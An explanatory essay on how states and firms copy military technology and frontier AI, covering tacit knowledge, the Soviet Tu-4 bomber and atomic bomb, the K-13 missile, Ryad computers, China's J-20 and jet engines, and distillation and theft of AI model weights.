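# Unauthorised copying of military technology and frontier AI: how it happens and whether it can be prevented

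## What does it mean to copy a military or AI capability?

Governments, companies and armed groups often try to reproduce technology that its developers do not want to share. For most of the last century that technology was military, such as aircraft, engines, missiles and, more recently, drones. In the 2020s American officials and companies began to complain that artificial intelligence (AI) was being copied too. An army that captures a drone can take it apart, measure the pieces and try to build another. Copying a leading AI model requires a different method, because the model usually runs on its developer's computers and outsiders can only send it questions and keep the answers.

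Someone who copies military technology or an AI system may end up with a working version but be unable to repair it, improve it or design its successor. Those abilities make up know-how, which a copier can lack even when they have the technology or its plans.

### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier AI model, one of the most capable at a given time, is a network of simple calculating units joined by connections of different strengths. Each strength is a number, called a weight, which an algorithm sets rather than a person. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, developers run examples through the network, and when the output is wrong the algorithm adjusts the weights to improve it.

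Developers train an AI model in stages. In pretraining, they train the network on billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound, which takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model has broad knowledge but is not specialised for a particular task. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, and the training procedure rewards good attempts and penalises bad ones. This method suits mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. Developers have also trained recent models to write out intermediate steps, known as a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

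After training, a model's weights are stored as a file. For a leading model, that file is probably several terabytes, according to Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who heads a Georgetown University centre on security and technology (*Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, 2026). Anyone who has the file can run the model on suitable hardware and train it further, without the research team, months of work or money that went into creating it.

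Most of the leading American developers therefore keep their weights private and sell access through an API, which lets customers' programs send requests to a model that stays on its developer's computers. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight". DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025 but kept back the training data (Fortune, 2025). Ten days later, another Fortune (2025) article reported that a researcher named Tunstall hoped outside groups could together "decipher the secrets of R1". These groups could already download every weight, but weights are the result of training and contain no record of the data or the sequence of steps that produced them.

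### Five things a copier can obtain

Outsiders got one part of the capability from R1's publication, but not the others. Weapons capabilities can also be obtained in part, so it helps to list the parts.

| What the copier obtains | For a drone | For an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| A finished example | A captured, crashed or purchased aircraft | The file of weights; an API gives only answers |
| The design | Drawings, lists of materials, the source code of the flight software | The architecture, meaning the layout of the network |
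| The production process | Tooling, tolerances, order of assembly, tests | The training recipe: which steps, in which order, with which settings |
| The know-how of the people | Engineers and machinists who can tell why a part fails | Researchers who can tell why a training run fails |
| The inputs | Engines, sensors, chips, composite materials | Training data, AI chips, electricity |

The items in the table differ in how easily they can be transferred. A secret about training methods may fit in a sentence or two of an internal message, as Toner pointed out, and researchers often carry such secrets in their heads from one employer to the next. No one person could remember everything needed to build a jet engine. Chip designs are of little use to a thief without access to a leading-edge factory, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, runs most of those.

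Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, does not fit neatly into the table. The copier never obtains the finished example. It collects outputs through the API and uses them as training data, so it has obtained an input. That is why Toner told the senators that distillation cannot steal a model wholesale, although it can let a developer shorten or skip some phases of the work.

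Reverse engineering means working out how a thing is built by examining a finished example. Engineers dismantle the object, measure it, identify its materials, test how the parts behave together and draw up plans. They must then work out how to make each part, which the object may not reveal. How far they get depends on how much of the object's working they can inspect. A cheap one-way attack drone such as Iran's Shahed, which destroys itself on its target, is a fairly simple machine compared with the American RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealth drone that crashed in Iran. Iran claimed to have reverse-engineered the Sentinel, but *Is China Ahead of America in Next-Generation Unmanned Aircraft?* (Gilli and Gilli, 2018) found no evidence that Iran had copied anything except the frame, since the version on display lacked even landing gear. The paper adds that the most important features of a modern weapon,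 especially its sensors and software, are not visible from the outside. For the same reason, a display model is poor evidence of what Iranian engineers did or did not learn from the wreck.

### What written instructions leave out

A full set of plans may not be enough to copy a technology. The best-known evidence for this comes from the sociologist Harry Collins, who studied a civilian device called the TEA laser, then a new type of gas laser. In the summer of 1971 he located seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. A Canadian defence laboratory had first operated one in 1968, kept it classified for two years and announced it in 1970. The laser was small and cheap, with equipment costing between £500 and £2,000, and somebody who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. It was also a clear test of whether knowledge had passed from one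 place to another, because the laser either worked or did not.

*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) draws on interviews at these laboratories and at five in North America. Several of the people Collins interviewed had tried to build a laser from written sources alone, but none had got one to work, even with unpublished reports. Those who succeeded had visited a laboratory with a working laser, telephoned it or taken on its staff, often more than once. Another British group built what looked to them like an exact copy of a successful laser, but gave up when it failed and they could not explain why.

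Some of this was ordinary secretiveness. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that people publish enough to prove they did something, but never enough for others to do it. But the builders also did not know which features of their own machines mattered. The success of one laser depended on the inductance of a transformer, which nobody had thought to specify because it seemed insignificant at the time. For another laser, the source laboratory passed on equations for the electrodes and the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One laboratory found the shapes impossible to make. Another British group filed them roughly from templates, and an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both succeeded completely, so the precision was unnecessary.

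Knowledge of this sort is called tacit. Collins (2001) defined it as knowledge or abilities that scientists can pass on by personal contact but that "cannot be, or have not been" set out in formulae, diagrams or instructions. Some tacit knowledge may therefore be written down later. By 1974 an unusually detailed article on the TEA laser had appeared, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, but the American laboratory that tried to follow it began by phoning the authors to ask whether the tolerances were really correct. In his 1985 book *Changing Order*, Collins observed that no scientist succeeded whose informant was only a "middle man" who had not built a laser himself. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes how Western laboratories took twenty years to repeat a Russian measurement on sapphire crystals, partly because they lacked tacit knowledge.

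This is a small body of evidence, and Collins did not claim that nobody could ever build the laser from publications. He noted that a British and a French laboratory had come within six months of the Canadians on a more advanced version. Gilli and Gilli quote a similar argument about weapons from Ashton Carter, a former US Secretary of Defense, and his co-authors: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen". People with such knowledge can be hired, though, and four of the twelve transfers that Collins mapped involved people moving for a long period. It is less clear how much of AI development depends on tacit knowledge. Software can be copied exactly, unlike a filed electrode, but judging why a training run has gone wrong seems much more like the tacit knowledge needed to build the laser.

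### Why the same information helps some copiers more than others

The number of visits a laboratory needed depended partly on the expertise it already had. *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) defines its title term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, assimilate it and apply it, and argues that this ability rests largely on what the firm already knows about related matters. In one of the paper's examples, students who had already learned the programming language Pascal picked up LISP much more effectively than students who started with LISP.

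Cohen and Levinthal argued that a late starter cannot gain this capacity just by hiring consultants or new staff, because some of the necessary knowledge is specific to the firm and comes only from working there. In a fast-moving field, a firm that stops investing may fall so far behind that it no longer recognises which new developments matter, which they called "lockout".

They were writing about companies. *The Role of Technology Transfers in China's Defense Technological and Industrial Development* (Cheung, Lucyshyn and Rigilano, 2019) applies the idea to states, where it includes factories and equipment as well as skills. The paper separates potential capacity, the ability to acquire and understand foreign knowledge, from realised capacity, the ability to turn it into output. Japanese and South Korean firms built up both after the Second World War through "know-how contracts", which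 gave them blueprints, staff exchanges and access to foreign manufacturing methods, and prepared them to reverse-engineer other products. For AI, the equivalent is a stock of chips, data and experienced researchers, without which stolen model weights are of little use. Copying therefore tends to help close competitors most. Its contribution is also hard to measure, since a competitor able to exploit a rival's secrets could probably have made some of the same progress alone. Toner, who thinks the evidence of Chinese distillation is strong, also warned the senators against assuming that Chinese progress rests solely on theft.

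### What "unauthorised" covers

People use the word "stealing" for acts that the law treats very differently.

The usual complaint against distillation is that it breaches a contract. The big American developers' terms of service, which API customers accept, forbid using model outputs to train competing models. Distillation is unauthorised when the model's owner forbids it. Companies routinely distil their own models, and developers largely accept distillation by academics who are not building a competitor. In an advisory of 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, FBI and cybersecurity agency CISA recognised distillation as a legitimate technique but objected to how Chinese companies use it, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. The advisory accused six firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, according to Defense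 One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The Chinese embassy in Washington had denied similar earlier accusations and said that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights", TechRadar reported. It is unsettled whether distillation can amount to more than a breach of contract. Toner thought that using it to recreate a competitor's training data could count as acquiring trade secrets by improper means.

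Theft means taking weights, documents or designs that someone has kept private. In January 2026 an American court convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, of taking large volumes of confidential information, much of it about the company's AI chips.

Evading export controls is a separate offence. A government forbids the sale of certain goods abroad without a licence, and the buyer gets them through intermediaries. The offence is shipping the goods without a licence, even if the buyer pays full price and copies nothing.

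Some unwelcome copying is lawful. Cheung and colleagues note that states widely accept reverse engineering if the copier acquired the product legitimately. An army that recovers an enemy's drone from the battlefield is not bound by any terms of service.

### Rediscovery and the use of published models

Two other activities can look like copying from outside. One is independent rediscovery, in which a rival learns that something is possible and finds its own way to do it. Observers suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on the outputs of an OpenAI model. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, Tunstall said he could not be completely sure that DeepSeek had not done so, but judged from other laboratories' attempts at replication that its method was probably good enough without those outputs. That is evidence that DeepSeek could have managed without them,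 which is weaker than evidence that it did. According to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, DeepSeek's researchers acknowledged that the web pages used to train the underlying model could have unintentionally included text from OpenAI's or other firms' models. A developer that trains on the public internet may thus absorb some of a rival's output without using the rival's model directly.

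A company that downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it within the terms of its licence has the owner's permission, so this case is easier to classify. The company gets a finished model but not the method for making it, much like an air force that buys a foreign jet. This is a serious option because the best open-weight models are only several months behind the best closed models, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

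### Three measures of success

How well a copier has done depends on the measure. One measure is performance, or how closely the copy matches the original at its intended job. Performance is easy to overrate because a copy may do well on widely watched tests and worse elsewhere. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, allowed for this in an April 2026 memo reported by ASIS International, writing that foreign products built by distillation could "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks" (standardised tests).

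Lag is the time between when a capability first appears and when a rival has it. Copying can shorten it. In 1985 the CIA judged that stolen Western technology could save the Soviet Union up to two years on weapons research projects that were already well advanced and up to five years on those at an earlier stage. The CIA was estimating an adversary's gains, but it had classified Soviet documents to work from.

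The most demanding measure is the ability to produce the next version unaided. Cheung and colleagues call this innovative capacity and describe the stages by which a country reaches it. The country begins with close duplicates, moves on to copies with some new features, and then makes products that differ substantially from the foreign ones that inspired them, before it attempts original designs. A copier can do well on the measures of performance and lag and still lack this ability entirely. Distillation, for example, needs an existing teacher model, so it cannot by itself take the student model beyond the state of the art. A developer with no other method would have to wait for somebody else to build the next teacher.

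## How did states copy weapons in the twentieth century?

Between 1945 and the 1970s the Soviet Union copied an American bomber, the atomic bomb, an air-to-air missile and a family of IBM computers. Its engineers' source material ranged from complete aircraft to a diagram with a written description. Each time they had to build much of the supporting industry themselves, and making a copy did not always enable them to design its successor.

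### The Tu-4 bomber

In 1944 the Soviet Union had no modern long-range bomber. Its factories had concentrated on smaller aircraft during the German invasion, and the United States had ignored its request for 120 B-29s, the newest and heaviest American bomber. On 29 July a B-29 damaged in a raid on Manchuria landed at Vladivostok, in the Soviet Far East. Two more landed soon afterwards and a fourth crashed nearby. The Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan, so it interned the crews. It later secretly let them leave through Iran, but kept the aircraft.

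In June 1945 Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the American B-29 bomber and gave him two years. The Soviet bomber force had not expected a home-designed equivalent before the early 1950s, according to *An American in Moscow*, an article from the Canadian museum organisation Ingenium.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009) reports that Tupolev's engineers took one aircraft apart in the reverse of Boeing's assembly order, kept a second intact for reference and flew a third to gather data and train crews. The wreck supplied spare parts. The engineers measured, photographed, weighed and described every piece, then analysed its material. CBS News, citing research by the historian Von Hardesty, reported that the work involved about 105,000 parts, 40,000 detailed drawings and 900 factories and research institutes.

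Stalin wanted an exact copy of the B-29, because a change to one part would force changes to others. This was impossible because the American bomber's aluminium skin was a sixteenth of an inch (1.5875 millimetres) thick, and Soviet mills rolled sheet only in metric thicknesses. The engineers used sheet of between 0.8 and 1.8 millimetres instead, according to Mike's Research's *Soviet Tupolev Tu-4 Bomber* (2023), a page on a personal website. For each part, they had to decide whether thinner sheet would be strong enough or whether the aircraft could bear the weight of thicker sheet. They could not settle this by measuring the original, so they had to work out what load the part carried, much as Boeing's designers had done. The finished aircraft came within one per cent of its target weight, though the authorities lowered their official strength margins to avoid more redesign.

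Instead of copying the B-29's engine, Tupolev used a suitable Soviet one that already existed, the 2,300-horsepower Shvetsov ASh-73TK. Soviet factories had built engines under licence from the American firm Wright for years. He also replaced the American machine guns with Soviet 23 mm cannon, but the Soviets had no substitute for the system that aimed the guns. The B-29's cabin was pressurised, which ruled out large openings for gunners, so the crew aimed and fired by remote control through analogue computers made by General Electric. These contained intricate parts and switches that Soviet industry had never made. Plastics, synthetic fabrics and lubricants were also difficult to copy.

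The first Tu-4 left the factory on 28 February 1947 and flew on 19 May, just inside the deadline. When three appeared at a Moscow air show that August, Western observers hoped they were the interned B-29s, until a passenger version flew past the same day. More than 270 Tu-4s were in service by 1950, and in October 1951 one made the first Soviet airdrop of an atomic bomb.

The Tu-4 could not reach the United States and return. Tupolev enlarged the design into the Tu-85, which was over 50 per cent heavier and had nearly double the range, but the government cancelled it after two prototypes. It chose the Tu-95, a Tupolev turboprop that covered the same distance much faster and was no longer a version of the B-29. Air & Space Forces Magazine credits the copying with modernising the whole Soviet aircraft industry, down to its smallest suppliers, and with a management style that the space programme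 later adapted. Those effects are difficult to separate from the money and coercion behind the project. Tupolev had been a prisoner until 1941, and people on the project worked 12 to 14 hours a day, seven days a week, on a schedule that Stalin's secret police chief enforced.

### The atomic bomb

Soviet intelligence knew of Western research on an atomic bomb by September 1941 and went on to collect many documents about it. *Notes on Dark Sun*, a set of extracts from Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb, reports that Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet project, mentioned about 3,000 pages of new material in a letter of September 1944. It also reports that a physicist who joined the secret police's atomic department after the war found about 10,000 pages in its safes.

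The most important source was Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. In June 1945 he gave a courier a detailed diagram and description of the type of plutonium bomb that the Americans tested in July and dropped on Nagasaki in August. In this design, called an implosion bomb, conventional explosives squeeze a plutonium core until it can sustain a chain reaction.

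The Soviet designers, under Yuli Khariton, were already working on their own bomb but decided that copying a proven one was safer. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, by the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995; reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, 1996), is the fullest account of how much work remained. Even with Fuchs's papers, the Soviet Union had to create an entire industry, including reactors, to produce plutonium while recovering from the war. When Khariton requested 70 people for the design centre, an official asked why he needed so many. The centre eventually needed many times that number.

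Engineering delayed the Soviet bomb project more than nuclear physics did. The scientists had little experience of mass production, and in 1948 the government appointed a senior mechanical engineer as Khariton's deputy. Soviet chemical engineers had to work out for themselves how to cast large explosive charges and make them detonate uniformly. The Soviet Union tested its bomb in 1949, four years after receiving Fuchs's description, slightly longer than the original project had taken.

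Khariton maintained that Fuchs's information "did not lessen substantially the volume of experimental work", but it did spare his team some decisions. The Americans had pursued several approaches in parallel because they could not know which would succeed. The Soviet team could concentrate on plutonium first. It also had guidance from an official American history of the project, published in 1945.

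Estimates of how much time spying saved the Soviet atomic bomb project are fairly close. Georgy Flerov, a physicist on the project, told an interviewer quoted in Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017) that it had saved one or two years at most. Gordon Dean, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, gave the same range in November 1950, according to the newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* gives a more recent estimate of six months to two years. Flerov had a reason to choose a low figure, since Soviet scientists and former intelligence officers argued publicly in the 1990s over who deserved the credit. Dean had no such reason, which makes their agreement more persuasive. Still, all of these figures depend on assumptions about how long the project would have taken without the spies.

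### Could states forget how to build nuclear weapons?

MacKenzie and Spinardi used this history to challenge the common view that nobody can uninvent the bomb. They argued that designing one depends partly on tacit knowledge, as building the TEA laser did. If all design and production stopped for perhaps two generations, the people with that knowledge would die without passing it on. Textbooks and drawings would survive, but a state that wanted the bomb would have to reinvent much of it.

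MacKenzie and Spinardi first draw evidence from the original atomic bomb project. Physicists expected the design work to be simple once they had the nuclear material. The newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* reports that Edward Teller recalled being advised not to join Los Alamos because its task would be too easy. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them engineers working on problems that the physicists had underestimated.

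They also interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of American weapons laboratories. By then, designers had computer programs of up to a million lines to simulate an explosion, but they insisted that the programs could not replace the judgement they had formed through years of testing beside experienced colleagues. Many opposed a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a motive to stress the importance of judgement, but the minority who favoured a ban did not deny that it mattered.

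The third body of evidence is the spread of the bomb to other countries. Britain ought to have found copying easiest, because more than twenty members of its wartime mission had worked at Los Alamos. With Fuchs's help, they wrote a manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating the laboratory's work. Planners had expected an atomic research establishment with fewer than 400 staff. By 1952 the programme had over 5,000, not counting industrial workers, and more than 1,000 of them worked on weapons. The team took five years and changed the design. Pakistan reportedly received a proven design from China and still needed several years to master it.

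Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, is a weaker example. It had full access to Los Alamos's written knowledge, yet its first two tests, in 1953, failed. Its designers had deliberately tried something new, so the failures show little about how hard it would have been to copy a proven bomb.

By 1995, five states had followed the United States in exploding a nuclear device, and their first tests all seem to have worked. Three more had built a device or were widely thought able to. MacKenzie and Spinardi accepted that this record counts, on its face, against their argument. The table uses the dates they compiled for the first five nuclear powers.

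| Country | Programme began | First atomic test | First thermonuclear test | Had staff from an earlier successful programme | Began by trying to copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 1952 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 1953 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 1957 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 1968 | No | No |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | 1967 | No | No |

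MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that every later atomic bomb programme took longer than the first, which would be surprising if written information were enough to build a bomb. But those times include producing the uranium or plutonium, and they also depend on money and urgency. France took no longer than Britain, even though it had no experienced bomb designers and was not working from an earlier design. The hydrogen bomb fits the argument even less well, because three of the four later powers moved from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb faster than the United States had. MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves suggested that tacit knowledge matters less for that step.

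States that started nuclear weapons programmes later knew that a bomb was possible, and they could draw on skills from civilian nuclear power. They could also buy equipment that the first nuclear powers had to build. Iraq bought a great deal of it but still had no bomb by 1991. It was short of skilled people, and an Israeli air raid had disabled its reactor in 1981.

Producing a plausible design does not require an experienced weapons designer either. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes an American experiment in which Livermore asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one using only unclassified information. The experiment did not include manufacturing, which had given the Soviet and British teams the most trouble.

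The evidence therefore supports uninvention less well than it supports a weaker claim, which Michael Dennis made in the CIA's journal in 2013. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, he argued that a shortage of tacit knowledge makes a weapons programme slower, more expensive and more likely to fail early on, but probably does not stop it. He still thought the delay valuable because it gives other governments time to apply diplomatic and economic pressure.

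### The K-13 missile

The Sidewinder is a small American missile that homes in on an aircraft's heat. In 1958 a Taiwanese fighter used one to shoot down a Chinese MiG-17, the first kill by a guided air-to-air missile. In the usual account, China recovered another Sidewinder from that year's fighting and passed it to the Soviet Union, where engineers copied it as the K-13. Smithsonian Magazine's *Sidewinder* reports instead that the Soviets worked from stolen plans and copied the missile so closely that even the part numbers matched. Those numbers could have been copied from either the plans or a recovered missile.

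The design bureau, later called Vympel, had already designed a missile, the K-7, so its engineers could compare the two. Amusing Planet's *How The Soviets Stole And Copied The American Sidewinder Missile* (2024), a popular account, lists what impressed them. The Sidewinder was built from separate modules, which made it easier to manufacture and use, and it was much simpler than Soviet missiles of the time. Its heat-seeking head, which contained a free-running gyroscope, was much smaller than Soviet ones, and the missile steered better and was more stable in flight. One of the engineers, Gennadiy Sokolovskiy, called it "a university offering a course in missile construction technology" and said that it had changed how the bureau approached the production of later missiles.

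This is one participant's recollection of a success, but it is specific, and the design lesson he describes could be used again. How long the copying took is less certain. Some accounts date series production to 1958, which seems too early if the work began with a missile captured that year. Soviet factories built the K-13 in large numbers for the Warsaw Pact, and China later copied it. Vympel later became known mainly for its air-to-air missiles.

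### The IBM computers

In 1964 IBM announced the System/360, a family of computers of different speeds and prices that could all run the same programs, so a customer could move to a larger machine without rewriting its software. Soviet computers were mostly incompatible with one another, which became a serious problem as factories and ministries began to use them for planning and administration. A compatible family would solve this problem, and one that also matched IBM's could in principle run software already written for IBM machines.

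Soviet leaders approved a plan for a family of computers, the Unified System or Ryad, in a 1967 resolution, but sources disagree on when they committed to IBM's System/360 design. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, recalled that about ten years earlier a senior Soviet official had leaked a decision to follow the System/360, at least five years before the official date of December 1969. The CIA also placed the final decision in 1969, when five Eastern European countries joined the project, but noted that work on some models must have begun before then.

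The copiers adopted IBM's architecture, the set of instructions and rules that a program relies on, but had to build the machines from their own components. Levin's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part II)* lists the first three Soviet models, with target speeds of 20,000, 100,000 and 500,000 operations a second, for manufacture in Minsk, Yerevan and Moscow. The machines reached users in the 1970s, when IBM had moved on to its System/370, which later Ryad models also followed. *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers* (1978), a survey in an American computing journal, called the family effectively a reverse engineering of the System/360. It judged the machines backward by Western and Japanese standards but of considerable technological and economic importance.

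Critics say this decision condemned Soviet computing to permanent imitation. *RYAD*, a post on an internet forum, makes the typical argument that designers had to follow an architecture IBM kept changing, using components years behind IBM's. The designers did depend on IBM, because a computer that departed from IBM's architecture would not run the software that had justified copying it. They therefore had good reason to wait and see what IBM did next.

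However, the Soviet lag in computing began before the decision to copy IBM. By 1967 the Soviet leadership had already concluded that its attempts to speed up the development and production of computers had failed and that the gap was widening. That year's resolution also called for new factories, more domestic development and a network of computing centres, but the government did not carry out these plans. Better Soviet designs would have needed those factories too. Copying IBM probably did narrow what Soviet designers could attempt, but the evidence that it caused the lag is weak.

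### Why some copies built know-how

All four projects required a great deal of original work, so effort alone does not explain why they turned out differently. One difference is whether the copiers could later stop relying on the original. Tupolev's next bomber did not have to match Boeing's, so he could keep what his engineers had learned about structures and pressurised cabins and discard the rest. Khariton's team already had its own bomb design in progress before it made the copy, and the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear weapon only a year after the United States. The Ryad designers also learned to build computers, but their machines had to stay compatible with IBM's, so they had to rely on IBM's specification again for the next one.

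The strength of existing industry also mattered. Tupolev had an engine ready because the Soviet Union had spent years building Wright engines under licence, and Soviet physicists could check Fuchs's figures because they could produce such figures themselves. Soviet electronics had no comparable base. The bomber and the atomic bomb also had Stalin's personal backing and priority for the country's resources, which may have mattered more than anything the engineers learned from the originals.

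## Does complexity protect the most advanced weapons from being copied?

The Soviet Union copied the most advanced bomber of 1945 in about two years. Political scientists disagree about whether any state could do the same with today's most advanced fighter.

The traditional view is that latecomers have an easier task than innovators. The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron argued that a country that industrialises late has an "advantage of backwardness" because it can borrow technology that others spent decades developing. Scholars of international relations extended the idea to weapons. An imitator avoids the innovator's dead ends and saves the cost of the original research, which it can spend on improving the copy. Later writers added that global trade and cyber espionage had made borrowing even easier. An essay on the website China-US Focus applied the argument to China and said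 it might eventually surpass the American military, but also that a country can waste the opportunity backwardness gives it.

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, by Andrea and Mauro Gilli (2019), accepts that borrowing worked for the weapons of 1900 but argues that it no longer works for the most advanced ones. According to the paper, an imitator gains an advantage only if it can acquire the necessary factories and skills fairly easily and the innovator's knowledge reaches it before the weapon is obsolete. The paper argues that growing complexity has made both conditions harder to meet.

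### How complexity raises the threshold

A combat aircraft of the 1930s had hundreds of components. By the 1950s it had tens of thousands, and by the 2010s about 300,000. Because the parts have to work together, the number of possible faults grows faster than the number of parts. Three hundred parts can form about 45,000 pairs, while 300,000 can form about 45 billion. The parts in most pairs never affect each other, but engineers have to find the ones that do, and fixing one fault can cause another. For example, Mauro Gilli told The Diplomat that a perfect component may corrode because of the metal next to it.

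Software also makes advanced weapons harder to copy, because it is not visible from the outside. The F-4 Phantom, an American fighter from 1958, had 1,000 lines of code, compared with 1.7 million in the F-22 stealth fighter and 5.6 million in the newer F-35.

Advanced weapons also tolerate less error than they used to. A stealth aircraft is shaped and coated so that little radar energy returns to the sender, and three screw heads protruding less than an eighth of an inch (about 3 millimetres) from the surface can spoil the effect. In a jet engine, an error of a tenth of a millimetre can matter. Soviet spies obtained information on how the United States made its quiet submarine propellers, but cutting such propellers required computer-controlled milling machines more accurate than any the Soviet Union had.

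General industrial strength therefore helps a copier less than it once did. During the First World War, Rolls-Royce delivered a reliable aircraft engine within a year of entering the business. Today, military engine makers use machine tools more precise than any that commercial companies have or need. The absorptive capacity a copier needs is now specific to weapons, and sometimes to one type of weapon.

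The knowledge is also divided among more people than it once was. A team of fifty engineers designed the F-117, the first stealth fighter, whereas more than 6,000 worked on the F-35. Klaus Fuchs could describe an entire atomic bomb to his Soviet courier, but an engineer who defected from the F-35 project could explain only a small part of the aircraft. An organisation can even lose such knowledge. When the United States tried to remake Fogbank, a material used in its nuclear warheads, it found few records, and nearly all the experienced staff had left. It needed ten years and more than $90 million to succeed. Fogbank is a small example of the forgetting that MacKenzie and Spinardi predicted, but it also suggests that a rich state can recover lost knowledge.

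### The battleship and the stealth fighter

Gilli and Gilli tested the argument on imperial Germany and China, two rising powers that tried to match the best weapon of their day. They chose China because it seemed an easy case for the traditional view that espionage and globalisation make copying simple. If that view were right, China should have managed it faster than Germany had.

| | Germany and HMS Dreadnought | China and the F-22 |
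|---|---|---|
| Original entered service | 1906 | 2005 |
| Copier's experience at the start | Little more than a decade of building warships | Soviet fighter designs of the 1950s and 1960s |
| Access to foreign technology | Limited, and partly ignored | Extensive |
| Military spending over the period studied | Doubled (1890–1916) | Rose about tenfold (1991–2017) |
| Time taken to match the original | Three to five years | Not matched after about twenty, as of 2019 |

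HMS Dreadnought was a British battleship with turbine engines and a main armament of only big guns, which gave it the firepower of two or three older ships. Germany responded badly at first. Its navy had known of the all-big-gun idea since 1903, but its yards kept developing obsolete designs until late 1905. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the navy, feared the cost of better ships and obstructed turbine research.

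German industry caught up anyway. The steelmaker Krupp made 6-inch armour that protected about as well as 8 inches of British plate, and Germany's chemical industry supplied better propellant for the guns. By 1915 German rangefinders were as accurate at 20,000 yards as a standard British model was at 15,000 to 16,000. Gilli and Gilli put the hit rates at the Battle of Jutland in 1916 at 2.45 per cent for British shells and 2.3 per cent for German ones, though training also affected those rates.

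Germany had some foreign help with turbines. Tirpitz persuaded a British company to open a plant in Germany, and Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, lists Germany among the countries that built turbines under British licence for years. Gilli and Gilli reply that German firms without foreign partners were making modern turbines by 1910–11. Although Germany matched Britain's ships, it did not win the naval race. When war broke out, Britain had 29 dreadnought battleships and battlecruisers to Germany's 17, according to the historian John Abbatiello.

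China began work on a stealth fighter, the J-20, in the late 1990s. Gilli and Gilli report that Chinese hackers entered Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011 and accessed about 50 terabytes of data, including designs of American stealth fighters. China also obtained an F-117 that had crashed in Serbia in 1999, recruited engineers who had worked for Western firms, and bought Russian aircraft and engines. In *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, Lewis (2014) recalled an American official telling Chinese counterparts in Beijing that spying for economic gain was illegitimate. A Chinese officer answered that building China's technological base was a matter of national security and therefore justified.

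The J-20 entered service in 2017, apparently in a hurry. Gilli and Gilli cite anonymous Chinese sources who admitted that it was inferior to the F-22. Its sides and rear were easier to detect, and its canards, small wings ahead of the main ones, increased the radar reflection from the front. It was also not much cheaper. Gilli and Gilli put the saving at 14 to 20 per cent, although the estimates they quote, $100–120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22, imply 16 to 30 per cent.

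Some of this evidence is thin. Little was known about the J-20's sensors, so Gilli and Gilli inferred that they were weak from reports of trouble with the aircraft's flight-control software. They also treated the J-20 as an attempt to reproduce the F-22. If its designers wanted something different, some of the differences were choices rather than failed copying.

### Chinese jet engines

The engines are better evidence, because China clearly wanted engines that it could not make. The F-22 can supercruise, or fly faster than sound without using an afterburner, which injects extra fuel into the exhaust. It can also swivel its nozzles to turn more sharply. The first J-20s used Russian engines that allowed neither. Later J-20s used an older Chinese engine with the same limits while engineers worked on the intended one, the WS-15. A WS-15 exploded in a ground test in 2015. China spent about $22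 billion on fighter engines between 2010 and 2015, yet three of the four J-20s at its main air show in November 2018 flew with Russian engines.

The difficulty lies largely in manufacturing. The turbine blades of a modern fighter engine sit in very hot gas, so makers cast them from nickel alloys as single crystals, coat them against heat and cool them through tiny holes. Mauro Gilli told Gady that impurities in the casting, or slight variations in the width of the holes, could be catastrophic. Engineers can learn a blade's shape and composition from a captured one, but not how it was cast. The political scientist Robert Farley and J. Tyler Lovell similarly argued in *Jet Engines?* (Lawyers, Guns & Money, 2018) that a thief lacks the trade secrets and skilled people behind a part, and at best has to develop the manufacturing process from scratch.

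China had also struggled with simpler engines. After building Russian Su-27 fighters under licence, it produced its own version, the J-11, which it claimed to have developed independently. At one point the J-11's Chinese engines reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 flight hours, compared with every 400 for the Su-27's engines. The J-15, based on a Russian naval fighter, had so little thrust that it could take off from a carrier's ramp with only half its fuel or only four missiles.

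### Were the two cases comparable?

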